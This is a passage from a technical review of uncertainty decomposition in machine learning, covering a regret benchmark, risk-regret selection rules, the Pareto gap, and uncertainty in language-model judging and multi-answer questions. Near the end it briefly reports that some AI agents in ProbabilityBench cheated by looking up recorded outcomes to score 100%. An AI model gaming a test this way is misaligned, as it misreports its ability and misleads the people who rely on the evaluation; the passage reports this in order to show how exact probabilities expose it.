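NatPN's score was much worse than random on CIFAR-10H, both at finding regret and at finding unfamiliar pictures, so it seems to rank inputs in reverse. NatPN's aleatoric estimate had a normalised area of 0.526 on the same networks.

On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one for finding regret, the model's avoidable error, in every method except DDU, thirteen of the fourteen. For a deep ensemble, the area was 0.450 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.478 with the epistemic one. The differences are mostly small under log loss, but under 0/1 loss the deep ensemble's areas were 0.072 and 0.347. The epistemic estimate for 0/1 loss is zero whenever all the members predict the same class, so it leaves many pictures tied, including those on which all the members make the same mistake.

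The choice of loss also changes the ranking of the methods. The evidential network falls from first under log loss to thirteenth under Brier loss, and the two regret rankings correlate at only 0.42.

### How far the usual tests agree

Out-of-distribution detection and active learning are good substitutes for the regret task only if they rank the methods in a similar order. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the regret ranking. The DCIC column gives the median over the datasets on which two training runs produced significantly correlated regret rankings.

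| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection, near | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution detection, far | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Ordinary selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret task with another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

"Near" means pictures that resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a model trained on CIFAR-10, or drawings and dolls for a model trained on photographs of faces. "Far" means clearly different pictures, such as house numbers.

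With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.65. The tasks could therefore be related, but they are not interchangeable, because even 0.65 is far below the correlation of 0.93 between two training runs. NatPN also raises the correlation by coming last on both tasks. Without it, the correlation on CIFAR-10H would be −0.03 for near pictures and −0.20 for far ones.

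For example, on DCIC with networks trained on annotator distributions, DDU was the best method on average at recognising pictures from another dataset, with a 92% chance of ranking them correctly. But it came fourteenth of fifteen on regret, with an area of 0.949, hardly better than random.

### Why perfect scores would also disagree

Paplhám and colleagues show that each task calls for a different score even when everything is known, so imperfect methods may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

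For out-of-distribution detection, the best score is the ratio of two densities, $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is in the foreign source than in the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the model. If a network has learned from a few hundred pictures to recognise hairless cats perfectly, its regret on them is zero, but they may still be much more common in the foreign source. More training data would reduce its regret on other inputs without changing the ratio.

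For active learning, the best input to label next is the one whose label would most reduce the regret over all inputs after retraining. If $D$ is the current training set, its score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[E(x'; D) - E(x'; D \cup \{(x,y)\})\big].$$

A strange photo with very high regret can be a poor choice because its label may not help with any other photo, while a photo with modest regret can be a good choice if it resembles thousands of others.

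Paplhám and colleagues compared the tasks on an example where they knew the true function, the noise and the densities. They adapted the curve that Jiménez and colleagues used, adding a gap in the training data between its hard part and its noisy part. They then used the perfect score for each task to select 20% of the inputs. Ordinary selective prediction rejected the noisy part, and the regret task rejected the places where the predictor was wrong. Both tasks rejected only 26% of the inputs that either rejected. Selective prediction had at most 1% in common with detection or active learning, and no other pair of tasks had more than 35% in common.

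They also tried using the true regret to guide active learning on real pictures, which is possible on DCIC and APPA-REAL because every candidate picture has an annotator distribution. On seven DCIC datasets with majority labels, choosing the pictures with the highest true regret gave lower accuracy than random choice in every training run on six of the seven. With annotator distributions, its accuracy was within 3% of random choice. An ordinary score from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, however, the true regret beat random choice by 2.8% with annotator distributions and 7.5% with single labels. Even a perfect measure of the model's avoidable error can therefore do poorly in an active learning test.

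Another problem with the usual active learning test is that each method retrains its own network, so the result depends on how well the network learns as well as on how well the score works for choosing pictures. A deep ensemble probably gains some of its lead from having five networks. Paplhám and colleagues therefore also compared 31 ways of choosing pictures for the same network. Under log loss, the active learning result correlated at 0.76 with how small the retrained networks' regret was, but at only 0.17 with how well an epistemic score ranked that regret.

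Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also argue that no single measure suits every task. They define the epistemic part of uncertainty as the loss a learner could expect to avoid by finding out the true probabilities, so each loss function gives a different measure. In their experiments, selective prediction worked best when the measure was based on the same loss as the task. Mutual information was best for out-of-distribution detection, and the measure based on 0/1 loss was best for active learning.

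The 0/1 measure's advantage over mutual information in active learning looks small in the benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues. It did better for seven methods and worse for two, but accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in most cases. The other methods use the same score for both losses or have no result for 0/1 loss.

### One rule for risk and regret

A user may care about both risk and regret. A hospital might want to answer as many cases as possible automatically, while keeping the average risk of the answered cases below $r$ and their average regret below $\gamma$. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is then to answer whenever

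$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The proof treats the two limits as budgets, each with a price. An input uses up $T(x) - r$ of the risk budget and $E(x) - \gamma$ of the regret budget, and a negative amount frees up room for other inputs. With prices $\nu_r$ and $\nu_\gamma$, which cannot be negative, an input is worth answering if

$$\nu_r\,(T(x) - r) + \nu_\gamma\,(E(x) - \gamma) \le 1.$$

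Because $T = A + E$, the Bayes risk has weight $\nu_r$ and the regret has weight $\nu_r + \nu_\gamma$. Dividing by the sum of these weights gives the rule. The regret never has the smaller weight, because it counts towards both budgets. The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero. This assumption fails under 0/1 loss, where many inputs have a regret of exactly zero.

The rule orders inputs by risk when $\lambda = \tfrac12$, as in ordinary selective prediction, and by regret when $\lambda = 1$. The 50/50 photo and the 98/2 photo tie at $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the ambiguous 50/50 photo gets a value of 0.17 and the 98/2 photo gets 0.47, so the rule first rejects the 98/2 photo, which the model has failed to learn.

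The theorem gives a practical reason to estimate the two parts separately. With accurate estimates of both, each user could rank the inputs for any mixture of the two aims by changing one weight, whereas a single score gives every user the same ranking.

### The Pareto gap

The Pareto gap measures how close a method's two estimates come to this ideal. The true components give the best possible combinations of coverage (the share of inputs answered), risk and regret, which form a surface in three dimensions. Thresholding every weighted sum of the method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates gives the method's surface. The gap is the average distance from each point on the ideal surface to the nearest point on the method's surface, counting only the dimensions in which the method is worse. Paplhám and colleagues divide this gap by the gap for a random ordering, so 0 is ideal and 1 matches a random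 ordering.

They also calculate the gap for each estimate alone and for the sum of the two. If the estimates contain separate information, the best weighted sum should have a much smaller gap than the best of these scores. The comparison favors the weighted sum because they choose the weights on the test pictures.

On CIFAR-10H, using both estimates reduces the gap by 6% for the median method. This means little, because regret makes up 69% of the risk there and the two have a correlation of 0.99 across pictures. If two quantities rank the pictures in the same order, every weighted sum of them does too, so a single perfect score is enough for every user.

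Pig and Treeversity#6, two of the DCIC datasets, are better tests. These figures are for networks trained on annotator distributions, and the last three rows are medians or rankings over the methods:

| | Pig | Treeversity#6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that is regret | 34% | 23% |
| Correlation of risk and regret across pictures | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of the methods' rankings on risk and on regret | 0.81 | 0.25 |
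| Pareto gap with both estimates | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Reduction compared with the best single score | 4% | 9% |

On Treeversity#6, which method ranks best depends on the task. PostNet was first of fifteen at ordinary selective prediction but eleventh on regret, while BatchEnsemble was seventh at selective prediction and first on regret. Having two estimates barely helped, reducing the gap by 9%, from about 0.31 to 0.28. A few methods did better, including BatchEnsemble, whose gap on Treeversity#6 shrank by 22%, to 0.19.

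This is some of the most direct evidence that current methods do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well on real pictures. The true parts are only weakly correlated (−0.16 on Pig and 0.15 on Treeversity#6), so the objection that they may be correlated doesn't apply here. However, the evidence comes from two datasets, and on Pig the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of only 0.56.

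On QualityMRI, by contrast, the second estimate reduced the gap by 25% to 52%, but this improvement could come from fitting the weights to noise. Each test set has about 60 scans, only 5% of the risk on that dataset is regret, and the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.02.

### Why most current datasets cannot settle the question

Paplhám and colleagues conclude that current datasets can rarely show how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because in most of them sorting the inputs by risk gives nearly the same order as sorting them by regret. A method that estimates only total risk can therefore score well on regret. The correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings on CIFAR-10H applies to these pictures and networks, so it doesn't mean that selective prediction is a good substitute for the regret task in general.

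The training labels are part of the reason, because an overconfident network's regret is highest where people disagree most. When the networks for Treeversity#6 learned from majority labels, the correlation between the risk and regret rankings was 0.98 instead of 0.25 on the same pictures. Training on annotator distributions removes some of this regret, so errors unrelated to ambiguity make up more of what remains.

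The limited number of votes probably makes the problem look worse than it is. On average, vote shares estimate the risk correctly but underestimate the entropy, so they overestimate the regret, which is the risk minus the entropy. If a model predicts a true 90/10 split exactly, its regret is zero, but with ten votes the measured regret averages about 0.09 bits. A picture on which everyone agrees gets no such false regret. Noise in the votes therefore adds measured regret mainly to ambiguous pictures, which makes the two orders more similar.

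Because of the same noise, even a model that knows the true probabilities cannot achieve a Pareto gap of exactly zero. Under the Brier loss, Johnson and colleagues' estimate from pairs of votes would remove the false regret on average, but the values for individual pictures would still be noisy, so a ranking would need many votes per picture.

A better test set would need many ambiguous pictures that the model predicts well and many clear ones that it gets wrong. Blurred pictures of cats and dogs would supply the first kind if the training data included similar pictures with several votes each. Clear pictures of hairless cats would supply the second if the training data had no hairless cats. Paplhám and colleagues call for new datasets on which risk and regret differ but do not build one.

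### What it means to count every error as epistemic

The benchmark compares each model with a predictor that has access to the exact annotator distribution. Any difference between the two counts as epistemic, whether it comes from too little data, too small a network or training that stopped too early. Paplhám and colleagues call this "operational epistemic uncertainty" and do not try to split it further.

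Much of the regret shrinks with more data. For networks trained on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, the average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 pictures with a different training recipe had 0.34. Nobody knows how much of that 0.34 more pictures would remove, because part of it comes from differences in how people chose the CIFAR-10 labels and the CIFAR-10H votes.

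Some regret can be removed without new data. If a network gives the right class 45% on every clear photo, its regret is about 0.8 nats on each. A single adjustment that raises its confidence could remove most of that, even though the network would have learned nothing new about the classes. This error is avoidable, and someone who relies on the probabilities would want to find it, although calling it "epistemic uncertainty" stretches the ordinary meaning of the term.

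This definition also disadvantages many methods, because mutual information and other measures of disagreement miss the errors that all of a model's predictions share. Jiménez and colleagues divide these errors into approximation error, which occurs when no network of the chosen kind can represent the truth, and estimation bias, which comes from limited data and from the constraints that keep a network from overfitting. They consider estimation bias more important for modern networks, which can represent almost any function.

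That seems a fair reason to mark a method down when the goal is to decide which predictions a doctor should check, because an error from bias is no better for the patient than one from missing data. But regret is the wrong target for deciding whether to pay for more training data. A high regret on a group of scans doesn't show whether the model needs more scans like them, a larger network or only a correction of its confidence.

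## Ambiguity and ignorance in language tasks

In one sentence pair from ChaosNLI, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. The second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 annotators, 50 said the first sentence implies the second, and 50 said it leaves open whether the second is true. Both answers are reasonable, because people under parachutes usually land safely but nothing in the first sentence guarantees it. A model that assigns each answer a probability of 50% has nothing left to learn about this pair.

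Such pairs are common in ChaosNLI because Nie, Zhou and Bansal mostly chose pairs on which five earlier annotators had split three to two (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). The new votes overturned the old majority for 25% of the pairs from one source collection and 32% of those from the other. Stray votes matter less here than in CIFAR-10H, but even after screening, annotators got about 8% of the clear test pairs wrong.

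### Whether models' answers follow human splits

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four large language models on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories of emotion. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, and the shares of its answers formed its distribution over the categories. The Spearman correlation between the entropy of the models' distributions and that of the annotators' was only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on comments from the same collection, reached 0.47, although its training data may have included some of the 2,000 comments. Sampling error lowers all of these correlations because each comment had so few annotators.

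One can also ask a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with sampling labels from the model, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking directly matched human disagreement better in 95% of the comparisons. This isn't quite a fair test of sampling, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same answer every time, even when people split 60/40.

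They also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. On texts where the minority had a third to a half of the votes, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the annotators' vote shares in only 18% of the comparisons. On randomly chosen texts they were closer in 62%, so the weakness is specific to texts that divide people. The cause is more likely to be training on problems with a single right answer than reasoning itself, because asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions on the divided texts.

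Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on three parts of ChaosNLI. Reasoning moved the predicted distribution closer to the annotators' in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. They then gave each model reasoning text written by another model. On one part, the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in distance from the annotators' distribution, while the model reading it accounted for 83%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer while the model's own tendencies shape the rest of the distribution. However, the distances varied little to begin with. When the models used their own reasoning, their Jensen–Shannon divergences from the annotators all lay between 0.072 and 0.083, where zero is a perfect match.

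A drop in agreement on texts that divide people is weaker evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people. A model that predicted the true label probabilities would show a drop too, because nobody can reliably predict one person's answer to a text that splits people 50/50.

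### Choosing which outputs an expert should label

Companies use language models as judges to grade the output of other models, and pay experts to check some of the grades. The judge's total uncertainty is a poor guide to which grades to check, because an expert's label adds little when experts are known to disagree. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) therefore tries to find the items that the judge hasn't learned to grade.

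The judge first predicts how a pool of experts would split. A Bayesian regression, fitted to labels already collected, then estimates how many real labels this prediction is worth. Call that number the trust $\lambda$. If the judge gives label $j$ a share $q_j$ and $c_j$ experts have already chosen it, the method describes the plausible splits by a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$\alpha_j = \lambda q_j + c_j.$$

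Suppose the judge predicts 50/50 for the parachute pair and its trust is 5. With no labels, the entropy decomposition gives a total of 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits are epistemic. After ten labels that split five to five, the total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls to 0.05 bits. Ranking by total uncertainty would therefore give both cases the same rank.

Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge, was given a description of each die, which ranged from no information to a strong hint, and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The method also used up to ten real rolls. Its epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true entropy of the die. Its aleatoric estimate had correlations of −0.12 and 0.45 with the same two quantities. The estimates separated the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly,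 but the regression was given how informative each description was, which a user would rarely know about real outputs. The judge's stated confidence was no help, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when it gave a strong hint, even though the predictions were almost perfect with a strong hint.

On ChaosNLI, each pair started with zero to ten labels, and each rule selected a tenth of the pairs to receive more. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual vote shares.

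| Pairs chosen by | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

Total uncertainty did no better than random choice, but counting the existing labels did about as well as the full method. The regression gave almost every pair the same trust, about five labels, so the label count largely determined the epistemic ranking. The results on real human disagreement therefore show that the method can find items with few labels, but not that it can find items that are hard for the judge. Lail acknowledges this and notes that no public dataset has both many labels per item and items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge.

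*BayesJudge* (2026) combines the votes of human and AI judges and measures how much uncertainty remains. On 1,000 items from SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, the human votes had an average entropy of 0.42 for the fifth of items with the least remaining uncertainty. For the other four fifths, the averages were between 0.70 and 0.84 and did not rise steadily as the remaining uncertainty increased. The measure is therefore useful for identifying the clearest items but much less useful for ranking the others.

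### Questions with several right answers

Open questions, unlike ChaosNLI, have no fixed list of labels. A model asked to name one of the three things a fire needs can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. A model that gives each answer a third of the time is behaving correctly, but one that spreads its answers over three cities when asked for the capital of France is guessing. A model may also word the same answer differently, as in "oxygen" and "a fire needs oxygen", so someone has to group the answers by meaning before counting them. Few datasets record how often people would give each answer.

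Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, estimated the answer distribution from Wikipedia instead of annotators. They reasoned that a model with unlimited training would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and that Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in for that text. They took clear questions with several right answers from MAQA, and questions that people can read in several ways from AmbigQA. For each right answer, they counted how often it appears together with the question's keywords, and used a language model to check that the passage supports the answer. For one question, they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, or shares of 35%, 36% and 29%.

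They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from these shares to the model's answer distribution. They tested two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 468 MAQA questions, 2,553 AmbigQA questions, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with one right answer each. The table gives the range over the six models. Each figure is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

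| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy: entropy of 30 sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the single likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR: variation among answers, with more weight on relevant words | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting: whether a wrong answer in the prompt changes the model's answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
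| Small network that reads the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The three-model ensemble had some of the best scores on TriviaQA but was no better than guessing on MAQA.

### Why varied answers stop being a warning

When a question has one right answer, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If a model splits its answers evenly between two cities, the right one has a probability of at most 50%, so the divergence is at least 1 bit. Varied answers therefore guarantee a large error, and consistent answers usually mean a small one if the model rarely makes confident mistakes.

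Neither rule holds when several answers can be right. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction over $K$ answers, the divergence is zero if the truth matches the prediction exactly, and at least $\log K$ if the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these two cases, just as a 50/50 output can't distinguish the blurred photo from the hairless cat. Ensembles have a similar problem. If three models are certain of heat, fuel and oxygen respectively, their mutual information is as high as it can be, yet the average of their predictions is almost exactly right.

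The scores also became less useful on MAQA as the models improved. From the smallest to the largest version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's performance fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA, though it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mostly when it hasn't learned any right answer, but that a large model has learned more of them, so variation in its answers is a weaker sign of ignorance.

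The size of the drop depends on whether distance from Wikipedia's frequencies is a good definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "heat" has a divergence of about 1.9 nats, because Tomov and colleagues give answers that never appear in the sample a probability of 0.01. A model that gives the only right answer to a quiz question 15% of the time has the same divergence. Someone who asked for one component would be satisfied with the first model but not the second.

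This case is realistic, because the chat versions of the models gave the same answer every time to most questions. This repetition may also help explain why many scores ranked the divergences in reverse on the most ambiguous questions. A model that repeats one of many right answers looks certain but is far from the reference shares. Counting in two other text collections gave similar results, so counting errors are an unlikely explanation, but text frequencies may still not be the right target.

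### When any right answer counts

The scores remain more reliable when they are tested on whether they predict correct answers. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) asked models for complete lists and graded how many of the listed answers were correct against reference lists they had checked themselves. On questions about world knowledge, the chance that the model's probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one fell from 82% with one right answer to 70% with several for Llama 3 8B, and from 73% to 65% for Qwen 1.5 7B. With an entropy score, the chance stayed at 69% for Mistral 7B. They conclude that entropy and consistency remain useful even when questions have several answers.

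They also note that a model given an AmbigQA question usually picks one reading and gives one answer. In addition, many AmbigQA questions have one answer that dominates the Wikipedia counts. Both make AmbigQA more like a set of questions with a single answer each, which may partly explain why most scores in Tomov and colleagues' test fell less on AmbigQA than on MAQA.

TriviaQA and MAQA contain different questions, which could account for some of the drop. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third is too vague to answer, so only a request for clarification counted as right. People checked the questions, and GPT-5 graded the responses.

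They tested 16 scores on five models. The table shows four of them, averaged over the models. A value of 1 means that the score puts wrong responses last, and 0 means a random order.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
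| Number of different answers | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

All 16 scores got worse in both harder settings, but none came close to random. The decline was milder than the one Tomov and colleagues found, probably because a model that always answers "heat" is marked fully correct here. Having several right answers makes the usual scores less reliable, but the near-total failure that Tomov and colleagues found seems specific to predicting the distance from a reference distribution.

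### Finding out first whether a question is ambiguous

If an uncertainty score means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, it would help to know which kind a question is. AmbigQA asks, for instance, what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia". Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one error predictor for clear questions, $E_u$, and another for ambiguous ones, $E_a$. They combined them using the estimated probability $a$ that a question is ambiguous:

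$$(1-a)\,E_u + a\,E_a.$$

For some uncertainty scores, using information about ambiguity improved the ranking of errors by more than 10 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. This is probably because errors became much more common as uncertainty rose on clear questions, but only slightly more common on ambiguous ones. Clear and ambiguous questions may also have different error rates, because the grader accepts any of the listed answers. If so, part of the gain could come simply from knowing the question type, which would help even without an uncertainty score.

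Recognising ambiguity is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B, an uncertainty score ranked an ambiguous AmbigQA question above a clear one only 54% to 55% of the time. Classifiers using the model's internal activations did so 71% to 73% of the time. These tests use a yes-or-no label for each question as the reference, not a distribution. Human annotators labelled the AmbigQA questions. Another language model labelled the TriviaQA questions and marked about 16% of them as ambiguous.

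*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) looks for ambiguity in the question alone. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. Earlier methods have a model write clarified versions of the question and answer each one, then estimate aleatoric uncertainty from how much the answers differ. The model's ignorance can distort this estimate. If the model knows only the American date and gives it for both series, the method misses the ambiguity. If it guesses differently for two wordings of the same question, the method finds ambiguity that isn't there.

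Nahum and colleagues leave out the answers, group the clarified questions by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is 1 bit for two equally common readings. When every reading has its own answer and the model knows them all, the two approaches give the same entropy. On three benchmarks with ambiguity labels, the new approach ranked an ambiguous input above a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best answer-based method. That is a small gain on a weak result, but the new approach also generated 4 to 26 times less text. It can't help with the fire triangle question, which has only one meaning.

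### Texts with exactly known probabilities

A second doctor's label separates ambiguity from ignorance for X-rays, but ordinary question sets lack the second, independently drawn right answer that would do the same for each question. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simulations to generate texts whose label probabilities can be calculated exactly. The simulations cover peer review, company defaults and an AI agent that may be leaking a secret. In each, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them.

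Suppose a company defaults if at least two of three problems occur, and each occurs independently with a probability of 50%. If a memo states that one has occurred and doesn't mention the other two, the probability of default is exactly 75%. A model that predicts 60% has a regret of 0.07 bits, which we can calculate without annotators.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each one 25 example memos with their outcomes for every test case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average regret on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two simulations. These results measure how far the models' probabilities are from the truth, but not whether a model can identify which of its probabilities are wrong, because each model outputs only one probability per memo.

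The exact probabilities also make cheating detectable. Some AI agents looked up the recorded outcomes and scored 100%. If the company in the example did not default, such an agent answers "no default", which has only a 25% chance of being right for a new company with the same memo. When scored against the true probabilities, these agents had an average accuracy below the best achievable from the memos.

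Because the rules are invented, a low regret here need not carry over to questions about the world.
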